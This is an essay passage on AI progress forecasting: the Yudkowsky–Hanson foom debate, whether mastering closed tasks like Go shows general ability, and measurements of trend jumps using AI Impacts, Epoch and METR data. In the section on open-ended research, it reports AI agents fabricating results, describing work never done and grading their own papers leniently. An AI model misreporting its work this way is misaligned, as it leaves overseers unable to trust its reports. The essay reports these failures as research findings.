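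Yudkowsky complained in a podcast with Sam Harris that Hanson's position seemed immune to evidence, and asked what would change Hanson's mind "short of the world actually ending." Hanson answered in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* that two very large advances in a row would be stronger evidence than one. He also proposed a test using citations, since bigger advances get more of them. If a few large advances account for an unusual share of progress in machine learning, a few papers should also get an unusual share of the citations, but Hanson expected that they would not.

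This is a real prediction about data that already existed, but the test may not measure what Hanson wanted it to. He cited research in *Science* showing that, in most disciplines, citations follow the same curve once one divides each paper's count by the average for its field and year. This could mean that big advances are equally rare in every field, or that researchers in every field cite their top papers at similar rates, however large or small the advances are. Hanson noticed the second possibility but thought it unlikely.

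Yudkowsky named no result in his essay that would have moved him towards Hanson's view. One reader of the exchange suggested checking whether AI systems would keep gaining ability over many years without becoming more complex, a test that seems fair to both of them. The reader thought AlphaGo Zero might be part of such a trend, but was only a single data point.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

Commenting on a forum copy of the MIRI essay, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that "a lot of the same things could be said" about OpenAI's language models GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020), which learned to predict the next piece of a text. He argued that a very simple standard design with a lot of computation had beaten all sorts of specialised programs, even without further training on the tasks, and that a year later OpenAI had made it much better just by making it bigger.

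Kokotajlo was less sure that one project had pulled far ahead of everyone else. GPT-3 fell short of the best specialised systems on many individual tasks, though he would have bet that it was far ahead on a broad collection of tasks attempted without extra training. A year later, he estimated that GPT-3 had been a year or two ahead of its competitors.

GPT-3 is better evidence than AlphaGo Zero for part of Yudkowsky's view because it combined a simple design with the breadth that Hanson had said was missing. When it wrote a working app from a short description, which OpenAI had not specifically trained it to do, Yudkowsky claimed a substantial victory over Hanson's model. But OpenAI's lead of a year or two fell far short of one project outpacing the rest of the world, and it required a great deal of hardware.

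By September 2021, Yudkowsky was saying in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* that events had gone well beyond his own side of the old debate. He was unpleasantly surprised by how little complexity a system needed before it began to generalise, and by how quickly such systems improved with more computation. He also softened his earlier view, reasoning that if abilities could rise quickly without self-improvement, AI might spend some time at interesting levels short of superintelligence before any foom began.

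Hanson's view changed little. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), he called it a vast exaggeration to infer that future systems would have little internal structure just because current ones had less than their predecessors. He argued that even the best learning systems had a lot of structure and that broader ones would need much more. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he put human-level AI at least a century away and thought progress was unlikely to be lumpy enough for it to arrive with little warning. A century now looks far too long, but he could still be right about the warning. More recently, *AI 170* quoted him as saying that AI offers "massive amounts of mediocre intelligence". The proofs of late 2026, which came some months after he said this, are hard to describe as mediocre.

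### Who was right?

The most careful attempt to settle the matter is still *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. These are its main verdicts:

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI arrive before computer copies of human brains? | Yes | Probably not | Yudkowsky, slightly |
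| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Do improvements to one AI project help others much? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Do algorithms matter much more than computation? | Yes | No | Hanson |
| Does AI need accumulated human knowledge? | Not much | Yes | Unclear |

Yudkowsky's worst error was about computation. In 2008 he roughly estimated that a desktop computer of that time could run a mind about as smart as a person's, and that one from 1996 might be enough. Between 2012 and 2020, developers doubled the computation they used to train leading systems about every six months, and this growth was nearly always crucial to the systems' improvement. His defenders reply that the hardware was of little use without the right algorithms. One commenter argued that sending today's research papers back to 2008 would have helped people more than sending today's chips.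 That may be right, but Yudkowsky did not predict a decade of enormous spending on hardware.

Other verdicts are also open to dispute. Several commenters thought he deserved the point on sharing, because developers mostly train new models from scratch and can't easily transfer what one language model has learned to another. Hanson's credit for predicting shared improvements is harder to dispute, since nearly the whole field came to use the transformer, and improvements to it help with speech, images and text.

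AlphaGo Zero no longer looks like the most important case for judging how much human knowledge matters to AI. DeepMind's later program for the video game StarCraft II started from human play, and developers train language models on a large fraction of everything people have written. Hanson was right that this knowledge would matter, but he had admired Cyc, whose builders entered facts by hand. Language models instead absorb facts from ordinary text with a fairly simple design. So one part of Yudkowsky's "world-wrecking assumption" has turned out to be false, namely that AI could not take in human knowledge quickly.

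Some critics reject Yudkowsky's picture of a single line with Hanson at one end and himself near the other. They argue that deep learning, the use of large many-layered neural networks, contradicted both men's predictions in different ways. Yudkowsky had expected a few deep insights, which a small group could turn into a powerful mind on modest hardware. Hanson had expected broad ability to require a great many specialised parts. Instead, large companies spent heavily on computation and human data and used both in a simple, general design. One commenter therefore judged Yudkowsky closer to right about general designs and how soon powerful AI would arrive, and Hanson closer to right about computation, investment and large projects that sell their output to the world.

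The success of simple methods is good evidence against Hanson's belief that broad systems must be complicated, but much weaker evidence that one project will leave the others behind. Competitors can copy a simple method, and its results may still depend on how much each project can spend.

Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, suggests that Hanson's position has become less relevant because Hanson expected the first AIs to be uploaded human brains, and machine learning has progressed much faster than uploading. That forecast now looks wrong, but it has little bearing on whether AI advances in a few large jumps or many small steps. Christiano later took up the case for gradual progress on that question.

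## The view that success at a closed task says little about general ability

Hanson's reply to Yudkowsky depended partly on Go being a narrow task. Some AI researchers go further and think mastering a closed task is hardly any evidence about general ability, however hard people find the task. A closed task is roughly one with fixed rules, a clear measure of success and as much practice as a developer can pay for. If these researchers are right, a landmark result shows how good AI has become at one task, and AI may be hardly any closer to human level.

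### Reactions to Deep Blue

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", published *AI as Sport* (1997) a few weeks after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. He described the match as a major sporting event and complained that the effort to win tournaments had harmed the science. In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the Drosophila of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists use to study inheritance. McCarthy wrote that if geneticists had spent the years since 1910 breeding fruit flies to race, there would be some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies", and he thought computer chess had developed in much the same way.

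Deep Blue needed many millions of times as much computation as a human player, which McCarthy took as a measure of how little researchers understood about intelligence. Early chess programs had discarded unpromising moves without examining them, as people do. Programmers gave this up around 1969, because the programs sometimes discarded good moves and a computer could examine all 40 or so moves in a position. People also think somewhat separately about different parts of a position, such as the king's side and the queen's side. McCarthy imagined chess on a board 32 squares wide. He thought people would play it almost as well as ordinary chess, while existing programs could not search deeply.

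He expected Go to expose both weaknesses. A Go position can have up to 361 moves, so a program has to discard most of them, and he considered dividing up the board "absolutely necessary". He was right about discarding moves, which is much of what AlphaGo's policy network does. But DeepMind gave AlphaGo no separate method for dividing the board. Its networks may have learned to do something similar, but if so, DeepMind solved the problem without first finding out how people solve it.

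In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), the AI researcher Drew McDermott began by admitting that a year earlier he had told his students computers would need many years to challenge the best chess players. He still thought Deep Blue unintelligent because it was so narrow. It could not recognise or pick up a chess piece, or talk about the game it had just won. But he rejected the popular argument that it lacked intelligence because it searched blindly. Any real explanation of intelligence, he argued, has to break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent, and a single neuron has no more insight than a search program. If he is right, describing how a system works is not enough to dismiss a landmark result, and it is better to ask how much else the system can do.

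*Does Deep-Blue use AI?* (Korf, 1997) objects to a different dismissal of Deep Blue, the claim on IBM's own website that it did not use AI. Korf, writing before the result of the second match, pointed out that Deep Blue relied mainly on search, one of the oldest techniques in AI. He worried that successful branches of research, such as expert systems, kept leaving the field, so that AI lost the credit for them and was left with only its failures and its newest ideas. Korf did not claim that Deep Blue was close to general intelligence. But anyone who judges the pace of progress from a list of AI's successes will underestimate it if people remove each success once they understand it.

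### What games leave out

Fixed rules allow a developer to write a perfect simulator, which a program can use to look ahead and predict the effect of each move without error. A clear score lets the training procedure identify which changes improve the program's play. Unlimited practice allows for a huge number of small improvements, as when AlphaGo Zero played millions of games against itself.

Most work is unlike a closed task. A hospital manager who decides to open a new clinic can't try the decision a million times. The law may change during construction. It may take years to learn whether the clinic helped, and even then the doctors and the accountants may disagree.

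*AlphaGo Zero Is Not A Sign of Imminent Human-Level AI* adds that Go players can see the whole state of the game, that the game involves no chance, and that simulating it takes little computation. It concludes that Go is hard for a machine only because of the huge number of possible moves. AlphaGo Zero's method also worked for other board games, but the program had to learn each one separately, whereas a person who plays chess well can use some of that skill in a similar game.

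### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, made the argument more precise in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He separates skill from how efficiently a system acquires it, and uses the word "intelligence" only for the efficiency.

Suppose two programs start with about the same knowledge and learn an unfamiliar card game until each wins 90% of its games against the same opponents. One needs 50 practice games and the other needs 50 million. They end up equally skilled at the game, but if the same difference appears across many unfamiliar tasks, the first program is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition. It is also the better choice for a new game when there is only time for 50 practice games.

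Chollet argues that developers can make a system more skilled at a task without making it any better at learning. They can build in their own knowledge, as IBM did with Deep Blue, or add training data. He gives the example of a lookup table that pairs situations with the right responses. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar entry and uses its response. With enough entries, it could play any video game well, but more entries would never improve its handling of situations unlike those stored.

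High skill at chess shows intelligence in people because they must have learned the game using abilities that could have served for many other things. A program may have reached the same strength by a shortcut that requires none of those abilities. Chollet's best example is OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the video game Dota 2 after playing the equivalent of 45,000 years. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found, within days, reliable ways to win.

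He also proposes a measure of how far a task requires a system to go beyond its practice:

Generalisation difficulty = H(S given T) / H(S)

S is the shortest program that performs well enough on the final test, and T is the shortest program that does as well as possible during practice. H(S) is the length of S, and H(S given T) is the length of the shortest program that can produce S from T. If S is 1,000 bits long and producing it from T takes 200 bits, the difficulty is 200/1,000, or 0.2. If T already works on the test, the difficulty is zero. No general method exists for calculating these lengths, so the formula is more useful for explaining the idea than for comparing Go with other tasks.

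Chollet does not present his definition as the only correct one, and it matters less for some questions than for others. Most forecasters use "human-level AI" to describe what AI can do, not how efficiently it learned to do it. If developers could train systems to do every job well enough, they would have human-level AI even if every system learned very slowly. Chollet's distinction therefore matters to the forecasts mainly where practice is scarce or expensive, or where the situation keeps changing. That surely covers a lot of the world's work, though it is hard to say how much.

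### The first-step fallacy

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues against the assumption that an impressive result must bring the field closer to general intelligence. She follows the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus in calling this the first-step fallacy. People who commit it imagine a continuous path from today's programs to general AI, so they count every improvement as a step along it. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

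Mitchell can draw on many examples from the field's history. In 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Enthusiasm and funding collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, after systems that worked on simple examples failed on harder ones. Several car companies promised self-driving cars for 2020 and missed the date.

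Mitchell also argues that people misjudge which tasks are hard. Seeing, walking and conversation seem easy because we are unaware of most of what our brains do, but they turned out to be among the hardest tasks for machines. DeepMind's researchers called Go one of the most challenging domains. Mitchell asks who finds it challenging, and repeats the psychologist Gary Marcus's suggestion that charades would be much harder for AI because it requires acting, language and an understanding of other minds.

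The comparison with a monkey climbing a tree to reach the moon is persuasive because everyone knows that people got there by rocket. Nobody had comparable knowledge of the route to general AI in 2021. Mitchell's examples of systems that people had hailed as steps towards something larger are Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and GPT-3. She was right that Deep Blue wasn't such a step, but GPT-3 now looks more like one, because developers have built much broader systems by extending the same approach. Assuming that no path leads from a narrow system to general AI is no safer than the fallacy of assuming that one does.

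### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

In 2026, several people who doubt that landmark results show general ability also expect rapid progress. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, consider AI transformative and think it will keep improving quickly. But they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks, where success is easy to check, and on open-ended ones. They focus mainly on whether AI can take over AI research, since many forecasts of explosive progress depend on this, and they complain that most tests of that ability use verifiable tasks.

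Few tasks are easier to verify than mathematical proof. A developer can run thousands of attempts and keep those that pass the proof checker Lean. This may help explain why AI solved famous problems in mathematics before it could do ordinary research in many other subjects.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, applies similar reasoning to the AI industry in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026). He expects models to become superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run large numbers of GPUs, where results are easy to measure, for instance as training speed or the cost of an answer. He also thinks AI could automate much of the research on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, within two or three years, at least for models of the current kind. He expects this to make AI much cheaper but not "dramatically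 different in nature", and he doubts that economically valuable superhuman abilities will necessarily appear outside mathematics and coding.

Kapoor and his colleagues tested an AI system directly on open-ended research. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), the Chinese version of a news story by the publisher of *Nature*, describes the test. They chose two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and had the system work on the same questions. The questions were how to control a chatbot's personality precisely and how to detect faults in a certain type of neural network. The system, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of computing credit for each question. The papers' authors then judged its work.

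The judges gave the system 2 out of 6 for one paper and 1 out of 6 for the other. The system did the engineering well. It ran hundreds of experiments in a few days, wrote a plausible review of earlier research and caught some of its own fabrications. But it settled on hypotheses too early, failed to go back when a method didn't work, and reviewed its own papers too leniently. It also kept narrowing its conclusions until they meant very little, and left much of its time and computing budget unused. Two papers are a very small sample, and the judges may have preferred their own approaches. Some other researchers thought tighter control of the system would fix part of the problem.

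*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) describes a larger test that supports the same conclusion. Scientists at US national laboratories each provided an unpublished idea for following up a paper and a list of conditions that a good follow-up must meet. Nine AI agents each wrote 15 papers, in subjects from plasma physics to quantum computing. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work that the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. Meeting every condition is a strict standard, so many of the papers could have partly succeeded, but the integrity failures are harder to excuse.

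But closed tasks must differ from open-ended ones in more than how easy they are to check. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. A computer can check success by measuring how much a technique improves a model, yet the best attempts achieved only 15% of the human technique's gain. Each experiment costs money, so an agent can't learn by making millions of attempts, as a Go program can. It also has to think of an idea worth trying. The study used only one technique as its target, and the result might be quite different for another.

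In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to choose better questions. They also mention an analysis by others, according to which AI's ability to direct its own experimental research is above a human expert baseline and doubling every three months. The weakness at choosing questions may therefore depend on the subject or on how people measure it, and it may not last.

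### Has the line moved?

The main reply to this view is that what counts as a closed task keeps changing. Its proponents have often named tasks that AI could not yet do, and later systems have done many of them.

| Source | Example given | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| McDermott, 1997 | Recognising a chess piece; conversation about a game | AI models now do both |
| *AlphaGo Zero Is Not A Sign of Imminent Human-Level AI*, 2018 | Dota 2, "far beyond our grasp right now" | OpenAI Five beat top players by 2019, in a version with 16 of the game's 100 or more characters |
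| Mitchell, 2021 | Conversational companions, much harder than many people expected | Chatbots that can hold long conversations are in wide use |

None of these people said that the task would remain impossible, so the table does not refute them. Mitchell had even listed solving complex mathematical problems among the things that are relatively easy for machines, five years before the proofs of 2026. But the table does show that "closed" covers very different tasks. A game of Dota 2 has hidden information and far more possible actions than Go. A conversation has no fixed rules or final score. An unsolved problem in mathematics has a clear test of success, but the solver may need to invent new concepts and has no existing solution to copy. By Chollet's standard, a proof that neither the system nor its developers had seen before is better evidence of generalisation than a win at a familiar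 game.

If people call a task closed only after AI has mastered it, their view can't be tested. No result could count against it, so it also couldn't be used to predict what will happen next. A more careful version treats each result as weak evidence, which makes it reasonable to ignore one result but not necessarily many. Suppose a landmark result is 1.2 times as probable if general ability is rising fast as it is if only narrow skill is rising. One such result would raise someone's confidence that general ability is rising fast from 50% to about 55%. Ten independent ones would multiply the odds by 1.2¹⁰, or about 6, and raise it from 50% to 86%. The true effect would be smaller because landmark results are not fully independent, as several may come from the same method or the same increase in spending. Years without landmark results also count as evidence against a fast rise in general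 ability.

### Results that would count

Chollet did say in advance what success at one test would show. He built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of 1,000 puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle gives about three examples of a grid before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People can solve most of the puzzles without practice. Chollet kept 200 of them private so that developers could not prepare for them. He predicted that a system as good as people at ARC could learn a wide range of human tasks from a handful of demonstrations. He called his claims highly speculative and said they might prove fully incorrect, like the hope in the 1970s that progress at chess would lead to broad abilities.

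*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that tests like ARC may measure an aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. Chollet made the same complaint about games, and it seems fair. ARC has a fixed format and a clear score, and it differs from a game mainly in that the individual puzzles are new. The paper also notes that systems using more computation beat the first version, and a harder one followed.

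The latest version replaces the puzzles with small interactive environments whose workings the player has to discover. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines beating the test as needing no more actions than people do in environments the system sees for the first time, averaged over all the private ones. According to ARC Prize, which runs the test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November 2026 with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. Anyone who accepted ARC in advance as a measure of general ability should therefore give these scores some weight, even if the puzzles now look narrower than they did.

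In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Arvind Narayanan (2026) says that his picture of AI as a "normal technology", whose effects spread gradually, holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as the recursive self-improvement behind Yudkowsky's idea of foom. That would be a much larger event than success at a closed task. Narayanan adds that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. But this is mainly a claim about how fast society changes, and it could be true even if AI's general ability were rising very quickly.

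Tests of open-ended research offer an earlier and clearer check on this view. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat theirs regularly with better models and have experts judge the resulting papers. If the experts start to accept them, the gap between closed tasks and open-ended work will have begun to narrow in the field where proponents of this view chose to measure it.

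## Whether landmark results departed from the trend

Christiano measured AlphaGo Zero's lead by how many years it would have taken to achieve at the old rate of progress. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has used the same idea to look for jumps in the history of many technologies. These records can help test Christiano's prediction that large jumps are rare in busy fields.

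### Measuring a jump in years

One first chooses a measure that people have recorded for a long time, such as the rating of the best chess program. One then fits a line to the earlier records, extends it to the date of the new result, and works out how far the result is above the line:

Discontinuity in years = (new result − value the old trend predicts for that date) / old rate per year

Suppose the best rating has risen by 50 points a year, and the trend predicts 2,100 for this year. A new program rated 2,400 is 300 points above the trend, so the discontinuity is 300/50, or six years. If the measure has grown by a steady percentage rather than a steady amount, researchers fit the trend line to its logarithm.

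AI Impacts measures a discontinuity, or jump, in a trend by how many years of progress at the previous rate it equals. It calls a jump substantial at ten years and large at a hundred. In 2020 it reported on nearly forty trends, most of them outside AI, and found ten clear jumps of more than a hundred years. One was the atomic bomb, which released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as earlier explosives. The group had looked for trends that might contain jumps, so its count is a poor estimate of how common they are.

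In chess, it found no jump equal to even ten years of progress. It used the Swedish Computer Chess Association's ratings of the best programs from 1984 to 2018, and the most notable departure from the trend was a gain equal to about four years of progress in 2008. The association tested programs that people could buy and run on ordinary computers, so Deep Blue is not in the series. The series also cannot be used to answer Christiano's question about neural networks, because most leading chess programs adopted them only after 2018.

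Before adjusting for hardware, Christiano estimated that AlphaGo Zero was an 11-year discontinuity in Go, which just passes the ten-year threshold. The earlier version that beat Lee Sedol falls short, at about five years. By DeepMind's ratings, it was roughly 1,800 points above the best program of 2012. At 200 points a year, that is nine years of progress in four years.

### How long AI took to cross the human range

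Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, asked how long Go programs took to progress from human beginner level to the level of the best player. Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968, and by 1987 programs were probably better than beginners. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in May 2017, so that progress took at least 30 years.

Grace points out that three games against Ke were too few to show that AlphaGo was the stronger player overall. But in October DeepMind announced a version that had beaten the May version in 89 games out of 100, a lead of about 360 Elo points. With that lead, the October version would have won more than half its games against Ke even if the May version would have won only slightly more than 11%, so 2017 is a reasonable date for superhuman play.

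AI Impacts made similar estimates for other tasks. Chess programs took about half a century to go from beginner to superhuman. Image classifiers took only about three years to go from the accuracy of an untrained person to that of a trained one. This is a much smaller range than from beginner to champion, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

Thirty or fifty years is not sudden, but the public mostly pays attention to the champion, and a program can pass one person quickly. A program rated 200 points below the champion should score about 24% per game, which gives it a 9% chance of winning at least three games out of five. At 200 points above, its chance is 91%. At the old rate of 200 points a year in Go, a program would make that 400-point gain in two years, without any change in the pace of progress.

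Yudkowsky's claim that human skill covers a narrow range is therefore compatible with decades of slow improvement. The gap in skill between a good professional and the champion is small compared with the gap between a beginner and a good professional. Anyone who records only whether a program has beaten the champion will see no progress for half a century and then a sudden jump.

### How the verdict can change

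The best long-run data on Go and chess programs is in Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), written for MIRI. She found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year over three decades, and chess programs by about 50 Elo points a year over four decades. Progress in both was fairly smooth over periods of several years. Her estimates were noisy but consistent with faster hardware accounting for about half of the progress in each game.

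That estimate matters when comparing programs on fixed hardware. Suppose a new chess program is 250 points stronger than its predecessor on the same computer. Compared with the overall trend of 50 points a year, it is five years ahead. But if only half of that trend came from better programs, the rate on fixed hardware was 25 points a year and the new program is ten years ahead. By AI Impacts' standard, it is a substantial discontinuity only in the second comparison. For AlphaGo, adjusting for hardware shrinks the lead over the trend, because so much of its strength came from extra hardware.

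Sparse records cause a different problem, because they can make what is mostly a change of pace look like a jump. Imagine that the best program was rated 2,000 in the year 2000, 2,300 in 2010 and 3,100 in 2020, with no measurements in between. The early rate was 30 points a year, so the trend predicted 2,600 for 2020, and the last program looks almost 17 years ahead. Now suppose someone finds a program from 2015 rated 2,700. It was about eight years ahead of the old trend, which had predicted 2,450. The rate from 2010 to 2015 was 80 points a year, and continuing at that rate gives exactly 3,100 in 2020.

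The early records for Go are sparse in this way. Programs rarely played in human tournaments, so they had no official ratings. Grace relied on informed guesses from a Go wiki and from David Fotland, who wrote the Go program The Many Faces of Go, and she repeated his warning that the early data are poor. An error of a few stones in the estimates for the 1980s would change the estimated rate of progress and therefore the size of every later discontinuity.

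Whether a result seems to depart from the trend also depends on the units used to measure progress. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for the software tasks that the model completes half the time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model family that improved steadily would seem to speed up as its time horizon passed through the easier range and slow down after it.

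### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index is roughly the equivalent of a Go rating for language models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. It estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, based on which models do well on which benchmarks. This puts old and new models on one scale, even after the easier benchmarks can no longer distinguish between the newest models. As with Elo ratings, only differences between scores are meaningful.

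Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, it announced in its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, ahead of the earlier trend. Fable beat the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, by five points. That lead equals a little over four months of progress at the earlier rate, which is tiny compared with AlphaGo Zero's lead.

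The index's yearly rise roughly doubled in 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked for the same change in other measures and found no acceleration in one of them, based on a set of programming tasks called WeirdML V2, where a single straight line fitted the data best. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their recent training on conditions like these. If so, the 2024 acceleration was real but uneven across types of task.

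### Pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published a quite different record. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most other techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict, and that tracking this learning is key to understanding advances in AI.

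Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate the loss. For each token in the test text, one takes the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and then the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The loss is the average:

Loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

If a model gave the right tokens probabilities of 50% and 20%, its loss on those two tokens would be (0.69 + 1.61)/2, or 1.15. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test text and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These three losses correspond to geometric mean probabilities of about 37%, 40% and 47% for the right token.

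In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR researchers Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models, all tested on the same private sample of OpenAI's own code. They report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is seven times as fast.

This is the sharpest acceleration in any of the current measures, but there are several reasons for caution. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, offers a mundane explanation. OpenAI had failed for about two years to scale up its pretraining, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the old rate was unusually slow and the new one is partly catch-up. A rough calculation supports this. From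 GPT-4 in March 2023 to the 0.76 model in the autumn of 2026, the loss fell by 0.15 in three and a half years, or about 0.043 a year, which is twice the old rate rather than seven times.

OpenAI's measurements may also be flawed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens, which affects the loss per token. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the graph was an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though he notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small. Raschka wants to see the losses plotted against the computation used in training. Without such a plot, outsiders can't tell how much of the faster fall came from better methods and how much from bigger training runs.

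The biggest limitation is that the loss leaves out everything developers do to a model after pretraining. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and developers reward success. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At 14 points a year, that 22-point gap is more than a year and a half of progress that hardly shows up in the loss.

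Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). That curve also falls over time. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but stresses that it does not depend on reinforcement learning.

In 2026, OpenAI's loss broke its trend and the Epoch index did not, which reverses the earlier disagreement between the measures. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a possible explanation. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use additional output, so a model that predicts text much better may not gain as much from thinking at length.

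### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR also tried to measure the pace of progress inside one company. From August to October 2026, its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. A speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

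Much of the published evidence is a graph of AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. In METR's best fit, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval allows for noise in the data but not for every reasonable way of analysing them. When METR varied its analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 (almost no change) to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, a figure *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports. METR thought Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

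Outsiders can check only part of this and must take the rest on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Kahn's *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (2026), METR could not publish Anthropic's own assessment of its fundamental algorithmic progress. METR had access to more than the graph, so its estimate deserves more weight than the graph alone would justify. Despite the redactions, some forecasters, including Davidson in *Updates from METR report* (2026), shortened their timelines because of the report.

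METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training computation. If that is right, algorithmic progress sped up by more than overall progress did. Suppose that computation and better algorithms each used to contribute half of a year's progress. If total progress doubles while computation contributes the same amount as before, algorithms must now contribute three times as much as they used to. If computation used to contribute a third, the factor is 2.5. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives the same range of 2.5 to 3 for a doubling due to software alone.

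METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, the user nostalgebraist responded to the METR report with another explanation. The Epoch index's yearly rise doubled in 2024 because of OpenAI's models, while Anthropic's rate did not double until late 2025. Anthropic may have got the same gain from reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI. nostalgebraist points out that the best models are not now improving four times as fast as before 2024, as they would be if the two accelerations had been separate and had applied to the whole field.

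This is a strong objection to reading Anthropic's figure as the pace of the whole field. It is a weaker objection to METR's view of the cause, because METR itself thought other factors had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. It was mainly the current speed that METR attributed to AI, based on evidence it could not publish.

### A jump or a change of pace?

If Anthropic made 1.9 years of progress in a year, it ended that year only 0.9 years ahead of its old trend. A search for ten-year discontinuities would miss this. But a doubled rate that continues eventually matters more than a single jump of a few years, because the lead keeps growing.

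One result can't distinguish a one-off jump from a faster rate of progress. Suppose an index has been rising by 15 points a year, and a year after some suspected change a new model scores 15 points above the old trend. A one-off jump of 15 points would explain this, and so would a doubling of the rate to 30 points a year. The result is equally likely under both explanations, so it should not change their relative odds. After another year, the best model should still be 15 points above the old trend if there was only a jump, but 30 points above it if the rate doubled.

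A landmark result such as a proof is even less informative than a regular series of scores about whether progress departed from the trend, since it shows only that capability has passed some level. The series also includes scores for the models that came just before and after, which reveal a change in slope.

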